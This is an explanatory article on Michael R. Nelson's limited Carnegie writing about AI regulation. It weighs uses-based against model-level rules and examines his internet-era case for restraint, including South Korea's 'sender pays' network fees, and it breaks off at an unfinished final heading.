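# Michael R. Nelson's Carnegie writing on AI regulation

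## Who is Michael R. Nelson, and what has he written at Carnegie about AI?

Michael R. Nelson is an internet policy specialist and nonresident scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. He worked on technology policy in the US Senate and the Clinton White House, and later for several technology companies, before joining Carnegie in December 2019. At Carnegie he has written mostly about the rules that govern data and networks. He discusses artificial intelligence only in short passages, most of them in his two chapters of *Korea's Path to Digital Leadership* (2024), a volume on digital policy in Asia and the United States that he edited with Evan Feigenbaum, a vice president at Carnegie. They are part of a broader argument about how governments should treat new technology, and that argument draws heavily on his years with the early internet.

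### From the Senate to Cloudflare

Nelson trained as a scientist, earning a bachelor's degree from the California Institute of Technology and a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. From 1988 to 1993 he worked for the Senate's Subcommittee on Science, Technology, and Space. According to his Carnegie Endowment staff profile, *Michael R. Nelson*, he was the lead Senate staffer for the High-Performance Computing Act, a 1991 law that put federal money into supercomputers and research networks. Al Gore sponsored that law as a senator. When Gore became vice president in 1993, Nelson joined him at the White House and worked with President Clinton's science adviser on what the administration called the Global Information Infrastructure. His work covered telecommunications, electronic commerce, and encryption (scrambling data so that only its intended readers can use it).

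Encryption was the first problem Gore gave Nelson's small team in January 1993, and Nelson writes in his 2024 chapter that policymakers were still struggling with it thirty years later. He still considers the period a success. The internet had fewer than a million users in the early 1990s and now reaches more than half the world's population, and he credits that growth largely to policymakers who usually made the right choices. The maxim he still recommends to politicians, "First, do no harm", comes from the same White House. He uses "digital leadership" to mean coordinated digital policy driven by a president or prime minister who makes the hard choices between goals. He considers the Clinton and Gore years the high point so far of such leadership in America, though he is judging an administration he served in.

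Most of his later employers were companies. At IBM he was director of internet technology and strategy. He began teaching internet and technology policy at Georgetown University in January 2009, worked as a technology and telecommunications analyst at Bloomberg Government, and then joined Microsoft's Technology Policy Group. In early 2015, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Nelson, Michael*, he moved to Cloudflare, a company that speeds up and protects websites, where he started the global public policy office. Many of the rules he writes about, on data transfers, network fees and copyright, directly affect firms like these. These jobs help explain where his examples come from, but they aren't evidence of why he holds his views.

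Nelson's career has been in networks, data and the politics of both, and he never held a post devoted to AI. In a 2026 comment for Carnegie he describes himself as a physicist, technologist and futurist. In the 2024 volume he calls himself "a pathological optimist" about technology, but adds that thirty-five years in Washington have taught him how politics and self-interest can get in the way.

### His posts at Carnegie

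Nelson arrived as director of the Technology and International Affairs Program, the part of Carnegie that studies the risks and governance of new technologies. The program was still young. Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie Names Director for New Technology and International Affairs Program* (2017) had announced Katherine Charlet as its first director. Nelson ran it until June 2021 and then stayed on as a senior fellow. His biographies from the following years differ on which program he belonged to. The 2024 volume places him in the technology program, while FWD50's *Michael Nelson*, a speaker's biography for a conference on digital government, places him in the Asia Program. Carnegie now lists him as a nonresident scholar in the Asia Program, an affiliate who is no longer on the resident staff.

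Nelson's move to the Asia Program fits the subjects he writes about. From 2021 on, his main Carnegie publications were about South Korea and its neighbors, and his work on those countries' data policies led him to write about AI.

Michael R. Nelson's views are easy to misreport because he can be confused with three other Nelsons. Arthur Nelson, whose work includes AI and cyber policy, co-directs the technology program that Michael Nelson once led, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Arthur Nelson*. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, wrote the chapter *Regulating AI in the Evolving Transatlantic Landscape* for a different institute, the Center for American Progress. In it, she sees room for the United States and the European Union to lead together in prohibiting the most harmful applications of AI. The third, also called Michael Nelson, is a political scientist who writes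 about the American presidency.

### What he wrote and what he edited

The only Carnegie item under Nelson's name that is entirely about AI policy seems to be an event held on January 21, 2020, a few weeks after he became director. The announcement, Carnegie Endowment's *Machine Learning and AI* (2020), lists him as a speaker with Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who chaired the European Union's expert group on AI; Lynne Parker, deputy chief technology officer in the White House science office; and Zachary Lemnios, who ran government programs at IBM's main research center. Two weeks earlier the White House had proposed principles for regulating private-sector AI, and the European Commission was about to release its own coordinated approach. The panel was to compare the two and discuss how Americans and Europeans could jointly lead on trustworthy AI. The EU's delegation in Washington supported the event.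 The announcement mentions a livestream but includes no text of the discussion, so it is evidence of Nelson's early interest in the subject but not of his opinions about it.

Three edited volumes followed, all with Feigenbaum.

*The Korean Way With Data*, published in August 2021, covers online authentication, cyber defense and data localization (rules that keep data inside a country's borders). Nelson and the Korean legal scholar Kyung Sin Park wrote the afterword about Korea's "sender pays" rule, which departs from the usual way networks connect by requiring a network that sends internet traffic to pay the network that receives it. The following month, Nelson moderated a discussion of the volume. The event announcement, Carnegie Endowment's *How Korea Can Unleash the Power of Data* (2021), presents Korea as a source of alternatives to American and Chinese data policy.

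*Data Governance, Asian Alternatives* came out in August 2022 and covers India as well as Korea. In their later summary of it, Feigenbaum and Nelson point to the two countries as democracies that are working out their own policies, and they reject the idea that a stark contest between democracy and autocracy will decide how the world governs data. Both books are indirectly relevant to AI, because machine learning depends on large amounts of data, but the editors' summaries present them as works on data policy and don't mention AI.

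*Korea's Path to Digital Leadership*, published on February 28, 2024 with support from the Korea Foundation, is the main source for Nelson's views on AI. Its theme is standardization, by which he means the wider process through which governments and others shape which standards, practices and norms are adopted. Nelson wrote two of its chapters alone. In the first, he sets out eleven "thorny questions" in digital policy and closes with four goals for policymakers: competition, innovation, transparency and empathy. In the other, he grades the United States on the same eleven questions for the decade from January 2014 to January 2024.

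AI or machine learning comes up in seven places in these two chapters. Four are in the first:

- Nelson opens with the complaint that Brussels and Washington are drafting laws to fix AI while they neglect more fundamental questions.
- He notes that the applications which grew up on a lightly restricted internet now supply the data that powers AI.
- He expects India's plan for opening government and commercial data to stimulate machine-learning applications, even if it succeeds only in part.
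- He argues that machine learning, applied to terabytes of sensitive data, can create jobs and save lives if governments revamp their privacy laws.

The American chapter has the other three:

- High-quality, unbiased data is essential for AI, and the public needs to understand how companies and agencies collect and protect it.
- The privacy problems that AI raises are among the reasons Congress has passed no comprehensive data protection law, since nobody has offered clear ideas for dealing with them.
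- AI developers could innovate faster if new approaches to copyright removed barriers to the use of copyrighted works as training material.

In six of the seven, AI is treated as a consumer of data, and the policy question is who may collect, share or copy that data. Only the opening complaint is about AI laws as such. Nelson does not discuss safety tests before a model's release, licenses for developers, or who should pay when an AI system causes harm in either chapter.

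His list of eleven questions also has no separate entry for AI. It covers internet access, broadband competition, encryption, cybersecurity, digital identity, content moderation, data policy and online copyright. The volume does include a grade for the "regulation of artificial intelligence", a C for South Korea, but it comes from another contributor, Byoung-il Oh, president of the Korean digital-rights group Jinbonet. Oh added the category and gave the C to both government and industry. Nelson could have added a similar category to his American report card but did not. The omission fits his complaint that lawmakers have fixed on AI and neglected more basic matters, though he never gives that as the reason.

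Nelson's most recent Carnegie text is a signed five-paragraph entry in *Unpacking Trump's National Security Strategy* (Acton, Brechenmacher and colleagues, 2026), in which more than twenty Carnegie scholars comment on the strategy the administration issued in December 2025. He objects that the strategy never uses the words data, information, media or internet, whereas its 2017 predecessor referred to data eighteen times. He mentions two federal AI initiatives, the Artificial Intelligence Action Plan and the Genesis Mission, as signs that some White House staff understand how much research and economic growth depend on good data. He does not comment on rules for AI.

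The record on AI regulation therefore consists only of an event without a text, seven passages in two chapters, and one sentence about federal programs. No known Carnegie article, paper or interview sets out Nelson's position on regulating AI. He finished the passages before the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, came into force in August 2024, and the 2026 entry does not update them.

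Other Carnegie publications don't establish Nelson's views, because Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy, as its event pages state, and each scholar's views are their own. Some of Nelson's colleagues have written about the control of advanced AI. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), for example, discusses a question that Nelson has not addressed in his Carnegie work.

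### Two places to attach a rule

Much of the debate about AI law depends on a distinction that Nelson does not draw in his chapters. Readers need it to see where his arguments fit in that debate.

Uses-based regulation applies rules to what people use an AI system for, such as hiring or lending, regardless of the underlying technology. For example, a bank that rejects loan applicants because of their race breaks American lending law and is responsible whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or a neural network made the decision. Such rules can be much older than AI. *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, from CSIS, another Washington research institute, reports that federal regulators had said automation does not excuse breaking existing rules and were extending their authority to AI without waiting for new laws. Uses-based rules can also be new, and CSIS gives the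 example of state bills on profiling and facial recognition.

Model-level regulation applies to the building or release of an AI model and places duties on its developer, regardless of how customers later use the model. CSIS describes state bills that would regulate training, the stage at which a model learns from data, through data protection and opt-out requirements. Another example is Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires the makers of the most powerful models to track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, as Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains.

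The choice between regulating uses and regulating models matters most for a general-purpose model, an AI model that can be put to many uses, often by firms other than its developer. A recruiter may use such a model to rank job applicants while a hospital uses the same one to summarize patients' notes. Uses-based rules put the burden on the recruiter and the hospital, who know the setting and the people affected but usually cannot inspect how the model was trained. The developer, who bears the burden under model-level rules, knows the training but cannot foresee every use. Supporters of uses-based rules argue that harm depends on context, and that rules on models burden harmless uses along with dangerous ones. Supporters of model-level rules reply that some abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, and that one developer is easier to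 supervise than thousands of customers. The EU has adopted both kinds of rule.

Nelson's seven passages fit this scheme poorly. His point about copyright concerns making models, where he wants fewer barriers. His points about privacy concern collecting data, which happens before anyone trains or uses a model. He states no preference between uses-based and model-level rules, so any claim that he favors one is an inference from his general statements about digital policy.

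## What does he think governments should regulate, and with which tools?

Nelson wants governments to set goals for digital technology and leave companies and users free to choose how to meet them. He argues this in the opening chapter of the 2024 volume, mostly with examples from the internet and cybersecurity.

### Standards and standardization

Nelson uses "standard" to mean a technical specification that lets devices, networks or programs work together. Groups such as the Internet Engineering Task Force and the World Wide Web Consortium have written them for more than thirty years. He writes that standards sometimes restrict what people can do online but more often help developers build safer and more compatible systems.

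Governments can influence which standards people adopt without writing any themselves. An agency that buys only equipment meeting a certain standard gives suppliers a reason to follow it. A legislature can tell companies to fix a problem, such as poor online privacy, and leave the engineering to them. Nelson calls this standardization, a term he takes from Carl Cargill, who has long studied how standards are made.

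Nelson complains that officials often ask for a single standard when standardization would serve them better. A mandated standard locks in today's solution and discourages people from looking for a better one. It can also weaken competition by favoring the one company, or the handful of companies, whose approach the government has picked.

The volume that Feigenbaum and Nelson edited has some historical support for this. In the 1990s the Clinton White House endorsed TCP/IP, the protocols the internet runs on, while many other developed countries were mandating a less flexible standard from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Kenji Kushida, who wrote the chapter on Japan, argues that Tokyo's homegrown standards isolated the Japanese market and left its companies less competitive abroad. But the TCP/IP case fits Nelson's argument less well than he allows. The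 White House did back one standard over another, though it didn't make that standard compulsory, so the example supports a rule against mandates but doesn't show that governments should avoid having favorites.

### The Cybersecurity Framework

Nelson's model case is the Cybersecurity Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. He calls it "a very successful example". The introduction he cites, NIST's *CSF 1.1 Quick Start Guide*, sorts security work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. It lists actions for each function without tying them to a particular product. To "identify", an organization lists its hardware and software, which it can do in a spreadsheet. To "protect", it encrypts sensitive data, trains its staff and keeps one set of backups offline. To "respond", it rehearses its plan for an attack so that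 everyone knows their role.

Each organization decides how to do all this. A small clinic and a power company can both follow the framework with different software, budgets and priorities. NIST (2024) issued version 2.0 two days before Nelson's chapter appeared. It has a sixth function, "govern", which covers strategy, responsibility and oversight. NIST suggests that an organization describe its current and target security outcomes, then work on the gap. The outcomes apply to AI systems as well as other information technology, so Nelson's model case already covers AI security.

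Nelson thinks the framework works because it identifies the problems, points to help, and lets each organization fit the solution to its own needs. The evidence of success is weaker than his praise suggests. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), a review by Congress's auditors, found that the responsible agencies had determined how widely organizations used the framework in only three of sixteen critical infrastructure sectors and had taken no steps to do so in nine others. The most encouraging figure came from 146 water utilities, whose use of the recommended controls rose by about 32 percent, but these utilities had asked for help and were probably more motivated than most. In 2020, GAO reported that all twelve organizations in an earlier review saw benefits, but all of them had chosen to use the framework.

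Agencies told the auditors that the framework's voluntary nature was one obstacle to measuring its adoption. A government that relies on voluntary guidance may never learn whether it worked, which is a drawback of the approach Nelson recommends. He could recommend making the framework mandatory while keeping its flexibility, since NIST notes that governments may adopt it through mandates.

### Tools besides law, and who coordinates them

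Besides legislation and regulation, the tools Nelson lists are government procurement, the "bully pulpit" (leaders speaking publicly about problems that need fixing), funding for research and testbeds, and norms on how people should design and use new technologies. In his chapter on the United States, he adds marketing and building international support. He gives no AI examples, but a government could, for instance, refuse to buy AI tools from vendors that won't explain how they tested them, or pay for a testbed where researchers compare ways of finding errors.

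Because so many agencies have so many tools, they can work against each other. Nelson's example is a company that keeps customer data because the police demand it, and the privacy regulator then punishes the company for keeping it. Better engineering can't resolve that conflict, though he thinks politicians often pretend it can and tell the technical people to "nerd harder". Someone has to choose between the goals, so Nelson asks for digital leadership. He credits Narendra Modi in India and Moon Jae-in in South Korea with taking a personal interest in hard questions such as digital authentication. In the Clinton White House, a task force of deputy secretaries and agency heads settled differences between departments.

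He later applied the same diagnosis to machine learning in a talk that November at the FWD50 conference, *Lessons on digital leadership* (2024). Its abstract groups machine learning with the internet and the cloud as technologies that affect almost everything governments do. According to the abstract, when agencies disagree about these technologies, the result is "three colliding policies--or no policy at all".

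Nelson gives leaders four goals to guide their policy choices, which he calls the CITE goals: competition, innovation, transparency and empathy. He doesn't define each one, but he says that policies should give users informed choices and encourage companies to put customers first. Transparency is the easiest to make concrete, because one of his options for data protection is to require companies, by law and by contract, to tell phone and app users exactly what data they collect, why, and how they protect it. So he is open to binding duties on companies. The goals can conflict, for instance when a disclosure that helps users also exposes an innovator's trade secrets, and he doesn't say which should come first.

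### Does this mean regulating uses and leaving the technology alone?

Nelson seems to lean toward regulating how AI is used, though he never says so. He says that politicians who ask for standards usually "are not trying to design technology" and often want a consensus about what responsible companies and users should do with a given tool. An AI law in this spirit would apply to the employer or bank that uses a model and would not tell the developer how to build it. His position on encryption also suggests this preference. Although criminals use encryption too, Nelson calls strong encryption vital and criticizes Washington for wavering in its support.

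Other passages don't fit this reading. His norms cover how people design technologies as well as how they use them. He closes the chapter hoping that "government can shape technologies and policies" to meet the CITE goals, and he admires India's government-led system for sharing data.

A bigger problem with the inference is that Nelson mainly argues about how tightly a government should specify a duty, which is a separate question from who should bear it. Model-level rules can be flexible. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have had developers of the largest models write their own safety plans, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan's Carnegie paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). A uses-based rule that made every employer run the same bias test would be rigid. Nelson's case against single standards counts heavily against the bias test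 and hardly at all against the safety plans. At most, we can infer from his text that he would look first at what people do with AI, and would want any duty on developers to leave them a choice of methods.

### A hiring tool under each kind of rule

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model, a software vendor builds it into a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer buys the tool. The tool then ranks women below equally qualified men. The table lists typical duties under each kind of rule, not the law of any particular place.

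| Stage | Uses-based rules | Model-level rules |
|---|---|---|
| Before the developer releases the model | No one has a duty specific to hiring | The developer tests the model and documents what it can do |
| Before the employer starts using the tool | The vendor and employer check the rankings for bias, and the employer tells applicants about the tool | The vendor and employer have no duties |
| When the employer rejects an applicant | The employer answers for the decision as if a manager had made it | The employer has no duty under these rules |
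| After the bias comes to light | The employer, and perhaps the vendor, corrects the tool and compensates applicants | The developer reports the problem if it is serious enough, and may have to fix the model |

Uses-based rules suit this case well because this kind of bias shows up when the tool ranks real job applicants, and a developer testing its model for dangerous abilities could easily miss it. Nelson's method would work here too. The government would state the goal, publish a framework of checks, buy only from vendors that follow it, and let each employer choose its own tests.

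Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, draws on history to defend the uses-based view. No single law governs how companies build computers, he writes, but someone who uses a computer to commit a crime is liable for it. His article appeared on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has an interest in keeping developers' legal duties light.

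The main objection to regulating uses of AI is the cost of compliance. In Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, Dean Ball quotes and disagrees with Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues that regulating uses requires officials to check on everyone and everyone to file paperwork, whereas a developer can handle model-level rules alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think uses-based rules can be just as onerous as model-level ones, and often more so. The rules affect developers too, because customers facing high compliance costs buy less AI. In hiring, the checks at least happen where the harm does, but that is harder to say of checks on every minor use of a chatbot in an office.

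### When the model's capability comes first

Uses-based rules work much less well against the dangerous abilities that supporters of model-level rules point to. According to an opinion column in the Washington Examiner, the release of models that can quickly find and exploit software flaws alarmed the Trump administration in the spring of 2026. Some officials wanted the White House to regulate AI the way the government regulates drugs.

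An amateur might use such a model to break into a hospital's network. Hacking is already a crime, so the attacker would have broken a law about use. But the attacker may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, and the hospital's systems would already be down. No intermediary, such as an employer or bank, would have had a duty to check the model before it was used. Only the developer could have tested for this ability and limited access in time. If thieves copied the model from the developer's servers before its release, there would be no customer to regulate.

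Stoica (2026) objects to regulating AI by capability, using the comparison in his title, *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*. This is a good argument against banning a model for what someone might do with it, especially since defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws. It is weaker against lighter duties, such as registering with the government. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens already have to do this, and people don't consider it a form of imprisonment.

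Nelson does not discuss a case like this. He hopes cyber defenses will improve faster than hackers' skills, and the tools he recommends would help the hospital protect itself. But they would not require the developer to tell anyone what the model can do, even though the developer is likely to know first.

### A registry, and other ways to reach developers

Carnegie published a proposal for that kind of duty seven months before Nelson's chapter, co-written by its president at the time, Cuéllar. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argue that policymakers know only what companies choose to tell them and so cannot judge which rules they need. Under their plan, developers of models near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, would confidentially tell the government each model's size, training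 methods, training data and known capabilities. They would not have to hand over the model itself. It would be illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, so customers could ask for proof of registration.

Nelson's objection to single standards barely applies to a registry, because developers could still build models however they like. The registry fits his goal of transparency, though he writes mainly about informing users, and it would inform officials. Hadfield and colleagues also accept that existing laws prohibit many of the worst uses. They see registration as a way to enforce those laws and to target later rules better.

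Deciding which models to cover is harder. The Center for Data Innovation points out that a threshold set too low puts needless rules on harmless models, while one set too high misses dangerous ones. Many proposals base the threshold on the amount of computation used in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan show how quickly that measure can fail, using the example of o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in September 2024. It outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the rules to large AI companies, identified for example by their annual research spending, and cover each company's conduct as a whole. This avoids measuring each model, but it still places duties on developers before anyone uses their products.

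Kyung Sin (K.S.) Park, Nelson's co-author on the "sender pays" afterword, made a different criticism. At an October 2025 meeting described by the Korean digital-rights group Open Net (2025), he complained that the EU and Korean laws regulate "only AI's application, not AI itself". He is wrong about the EU, where the makers of the most capable models have the duty to report serious incidents that the Institute for Law & AI describes. But his real concern is training data, and reporting incidents does nothing to improve it. He suspects, for example, that Amazon's hiring data included too few successful female executives. In the hiring case above, the employer could stop using the biased tool but couldn't repair the data behind the model.

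Park wants developers and civic groups to make training data more diverse and remove its worst content. He suggests that the law might require this process while barring the government from choosing what to add or remove. This proposal is very close to Nelson's idea of standardization and shows that the idea can work at the level of the model, though it isn't evidence that Nelson agrees.

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper from the Hoover Institution at Stanford, makes a stronger case for treating uses and development separately. He considers rules on domestic uses feasible and already under way, and hiring is the first use he lists. He argues that controlling the worldwide development of more capable AI is not feasible, because inspectors have nothing like uranium to track, countries will break agreements that reduce their power, and the benefits of AI are too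 broad for voters to accept restraint for long. But he would still require leading developers in the United States to keep records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to make them available confidentially to a government body. This requirement brings his position closer to the registry than his distinction between uses and development suggests.

Koonin may also overstate how hard it is for governments to regulate development. He writes that a bedroom can now serve as a laboratory, but Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms building the most advanced systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. National rules could cover those firms, even if they could not stop others from copying the results later.

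Alexander Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, sounds at first more like Nelson. In Harvard Magazine's interview *Harvard Expert*, he asks why governments should treat AI differently from other products. He thinks catastrophic risks from the most advanced models get disproportionate attention compared with AI in finance, healthcare and employment. But he wants accountability for development and deployment as well as use, and he worries about AI agents that act on their own. Ordinary product law also applies to manufacturers. For example, a carmaker has to meet safety rules before anyone drives the car. Regulating AI like any other technology could therefore still impose duties on the people who build it.

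## Why does he warn against early or heavy rules, and does the record bear him out?

Nelson bases his case for restraint on the history of the internet. The Clinton White House borrowed "First, do no harm" from medicine, he writes, and he has tried ever since to "stop stupid stuff" that could hold the internet back. In his account, policymakers left innovators and users plenty of room to experiment, and the results included e-commerce, videoconferencing, digital libraries and the first trillion-dollar companies. He warns that officials, executives and campaigners now propose "simple-sounding laws or regulations" with complex and harmful effects. Some mean well and want to protect children or catch terrorists, while others are protecting their profits.

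He makes none of these claims about AI in particular. In Feigenbaum and Nelson's 2024 volume, he recommends the maxim for digital policy as a whole, so it presumably covers AI. His warning about simple-sounding rules, however, concerns the internet and the cloud. His remark on copyright comes closest to addressing AI, and he complains that AI laws distract lawmakers, not that they would do harm. Anyone who uses his argument to oppose AI rules has to show both that the history supports it and that AI resembles the internet in the ways that matter.

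### Who pays whom in South Korea

The example Nelson has studied most closely is South Korea's "sender pays" rule, which he and Park criticized in their afterword to *The Korean Way With Data* (Feigenbaum and Nelson, 2021).

Networks usually connect in one of two ways. In peering, two networks exchange their customers' traffic directly, nearly always for free. In transit, a smaller network pays a larger one to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. On January 1, 2016, Korea ended free peering between its largest carriers by requiring networks of the same tier to pay each other according to how much traffic they sent. The top tier consists of KT, SK Broadband and LG U+. Together they serve 91 percent of the country's fixed-broadband subscribers, according to *Implications of IP interconnection* (2025), an Analysys Mason consultancy report that Amazon Web Services paid for.

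Nelson's 2024 chapter describes the rule differently, as one that makes smaller networks pay the dominant carriers. But small networks already paid large ones before 2016, and still do in most countries. Korea added a compulsory payment between equal networks.

The rule did not mention content companies, but it soon affected them. KT kept a Facebook cache (a local store of popular content) from which customers of the other two carriers fetched videos and photos. The new rule made KT the sender of that traffic, so its rivals billed KT, and KT asked Facebook to cover the cost. Facebook refused and sent the two rivals' traffic through Hong Kong. *When Over-The-Top Is Over the Top* (Jeong and Ali, 2026) reports that access became 2.4 times slower for LG U+ customers and 4.5 times slower for SK Broadband's. The regulator fined Facebook about $367,000, but the courts overturned the fine.

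This gave content companies a reason to keep their servers out of Korea. A cache inside one carrier's network creates a bill whenever another carrier's customers use it, but a server in Tokyo or Hong Kong does not.

### What happened to prices and service

Nelson and Park report that transit in Seoul typically cost eight to ten times as much as in London or Frankfurt. Elsewhere in Asia, prices were falling by about 20 percent a year. A data-center company told Analysys Mason that it paid $0.10 to $0.50 per megabit per second in Singapore and was quoted more than $1 in Korea. At those prices, a video service that needs ten gigabits per second would pay $1,000 to $5,000 a month in Singapore and over $10,000 in Korea. The data-center company's client decided not to put equipment in Korea.

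These comparisons don't prove that the rule caused the high prices. Nelson and Park give no Seoul price from before 2016, and they acknowledge that three carriers already dominated the mobile market. The government also loosened the rule. Under a plan it announced at the end of 2019, carriers would owe each other nothing unless one sent more than 1.8 times as much traffic as it received. The most lopsided ratio the ministry published for late 2020 was 1.41, so the three carriers probably owed each other no fees by then. Nelson and Park don't mention this change, although they were writing in 2021.

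Analysys Mason's explanation is that the rule had already weakened competition. Carriers had learned they could earn money by receiving traffic, so they stopped competing to carry it for content companies. One Korean content company said all three carriers sought its business before 2016, but two then stopped. This account is more useful than a comparison with London because it describes a change over time, but it comes from one anonymous company that would benefit from lower fees.

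The evidence that content moved abroad is stronger. Meta has caches inside every major carrier's network in Japan, Australia, Singapore and the Philippines, but none inside those of the major Korean carriers. In July 2025, Korean users typically waited about 20 milliseconds for a response from Facebook during the day and twice as long in the evening. Only two new international submarine cables reached Korea between 2016 and 2024, and companies had announced both before the rule changed.

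Nelson and Park also predicted that the policy would reduce investment in networks and slow Korea's digital transformation, but the evidence for this is much less clear. Korea has 47 fixed-broadband subscriptions per 100 people, against an average of 36 across the OECD's mostly rich member countries, and its download speeds rank eleventh in the world. Even Analysys Mason says that service remains relatively good, partly because the carriers paid for more international capacity.

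The best support for Nelson's warning is how one rule led to another in Korea. The first rule covered payments between carriers. After Facebook rerouted its traffic, the National Assembly made large content companies responsible for keeping their services stable. Twitch, a live-streaming site, cut its video quality in Korea in 2022 to save on network fees, which it said were ten times higher than in most other countries. It left in February 2024, and that same month the regulator fined it $327,000 for degrading its service.

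However, Korea's government imposed the fees on a mature market, about two decades after the internet opened to commerce. Although the case shows how a badly designed rule can do damage, it isn't evidence that governments should wait before regulating a new technology.

### The carriers' case

Korea's carriers argue that a few foreign companies fill their networks without paying for them. Jeong and Ali cite ministry figures showing that Google accounts for 27.1 percent of average daily traffic, Netflix for 7.2 percent and Meta for 3.5 percent. Naver and Kakao, the largest Korean platforms, each generate less than 2 percent and do pay. In Asia Economy's *Payment of Network Usage Fees Required for Sustainable Growth of Internet Ecosystem*, an executive of the carriers' association warned of a tragedy of the commons if large technology companies keep refusing to pay. Critics of the fees reply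 that subscribers request this traffic and have already paid their carrier to deliver it.

Layton, Jitsuzumi and Cho (2026), in *Twenty Years of Network Usage Fees in South Korea*, conclude that the fees have not harmed users or the Korean content market and have supported investment in broadband. An opinion article, Money Today's *韓 망사용료, 모두에게 이로운 이유* (2026), likewise points to the worldwide success of Korean entertainment. That success is evidence against the claim that the fees ruined Korean content, but it can't show how the industry would have done without them. Layton and colleagues also study a broader subject, the fees that content companies have paid to carriers since 2005, while Nelson mainly criticizes the 2016 rule on payments between carriers, which could be a mistake even if the older fees were harmless.

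Nearly everyone who has written about the dispute has a connection to one side. Cha reports in *Big Tech Selfishness Ignored by Network Usage Fees... Netflix Act Needed* that SK Broadband presented Layton as its overseas expert. Park is executive director of Open Net, which Jeong and Ali describe as sponsored by Google Korea. The afterword draws on his Open Net blog posts. Nelson's former employer, Cloudflare, has complained publicly about Korean prices.

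By 2024 Nelson was calling the Korean policy an "obvious failure". Besides the afterword, he cites Wagener's *Myths Surrounding Network Usage Fees* (2023), a paper from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies that oppose the fees. ITIF's *South Korea's Network Fees* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, reaches a similar conclusion but relies heavily on the same paper, so it adds little independent support. It usefully adds that Korean content companies suffer most because they cannot easily move their servers abroad. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Nelson's: the rule pushed content out of the country and probably kept prices high, but most users still had fast connections.

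Nelson also worried that Europe would copy Korea. European telecom regulators had rejected a sender-pays proposal in 2012, warning that carriers could use their control over access to customers to make monopoly profits. Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, revived the idea, and Nelson criticized him for it. By August 2025 the EU was reviewing its telecom rules again, but Analysys Mason saw early signs that it might leave out fees for content companies. The argument continued in Korea, where a legislator said in October 2025 that Google should pay at least $149 million.

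### The harm of not deciding

Nelson thinks governments also do harm by putting off decisions, so "First, do no harm" is not simply advice to wait. His main example is strong encryption, which governments could either promote everywhere or limit so that the police can read messages. He writes that for more than twenty years most have instead pursued both goals at once and kept arguing.

Washington was indecisive about encryption under both parties. During the first Trump administration, the government's standards agency urged wider use of strong encryption while the attorney general, Bill Barr, asked for back doors that would let the police in. Biden's officials also sought police access and did not publicly oppose British proposals to make companies decrypt messages. Nelson expects such indecision to make people less willing to trust new cloud services and connected devices. "We may never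 know what opportunities we would miss," he writes, but he is sure hackers would benefit.

Nelson's views on data protection are even harder to read as hands-off. One of the three outcomes he lists is that businesses and governments find more ways to "scoop up, combine, and abuse" personal data. He thinks society needs more data, and cites the phone location records that helped some countries slow the coronavirus, but he wants new privacy laws and business practices alongside it. He calls for "rapid (but well-considered) action" on all eleven of his questions and says that governments "do not have the luxury of time".

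Two years later, in Acton and colleagues, he again faults a government for doing too little. He writes that the administration's security strategy ignores an urgent need for countries to work together to share, verify and protect data.

Nelson's maxim warns against careless action, though his own examples also count against endless delay. He gives no method for deciding whether to act or wait when a government is unsure which would do more harm, as is usually the case with AI.

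### Other readings of the 1990s

Nelson's history also leaves out some of the regulation that helped the internet grow. He credits Gore with more than three years of work on the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which he says removed barriers to competition. Removing them took a lot of government work, including more than 100 rulemakings and other actions by the Federal Communications Commission under the Act, according to Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), an essay written for the law's thirtieth anniversary. Established companies owned many of the chokepoints the commission had to deal with. Washington regulated the companies that owned the wires much more than it regulated websites.

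The Brookings essay agrees with Nelson that openness produced the early internet's burst of innovation. But it argues that Google and Facebook, after growing up on open networks, built closed systems that protected them from newcomers. They also left the public to deal with lost privacy, misinformation and harm to children. Nelson counts trillion-dollar companies as a success of American policy, while the essay treats companies of that size as a problem policy failed to prevent.

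Nicholas Carr, a technology writer, goes further in his 2025 book *Superbloom*. According to a review quoted in Slashdot's *Should the Government Have Regulated the Early Internet*, he argues that Congress ignored its own precedents when it gave digital media free rein in 1996. The law dropped an old distinction between private communication and broadcasting, and by 2004 Google could announce that it would scan the contents of Gmail messages. Carr considers ways to slow posting and sharing on social media but concludes that it is too late, because people have built their lives around doing both instantly.

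Carr's account has its own weakness. The same 1996 law contained Section 230, which protects websites from most liability for what their users post. Congress chose to grant that protection, so some of the harms Carr describes followed from a law and not simply from the absence of one. It is also hard to know whether Congress in 1996 could have written good rules for social networks, which did not yet exist.

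Nelson, Carr and the Brookings essay mostly agree about what happened but disagree about how to weigh the growth against the damage. Nelson's figures for users and company values can't resolve that disagreement.

### How well the comparison with AI holds

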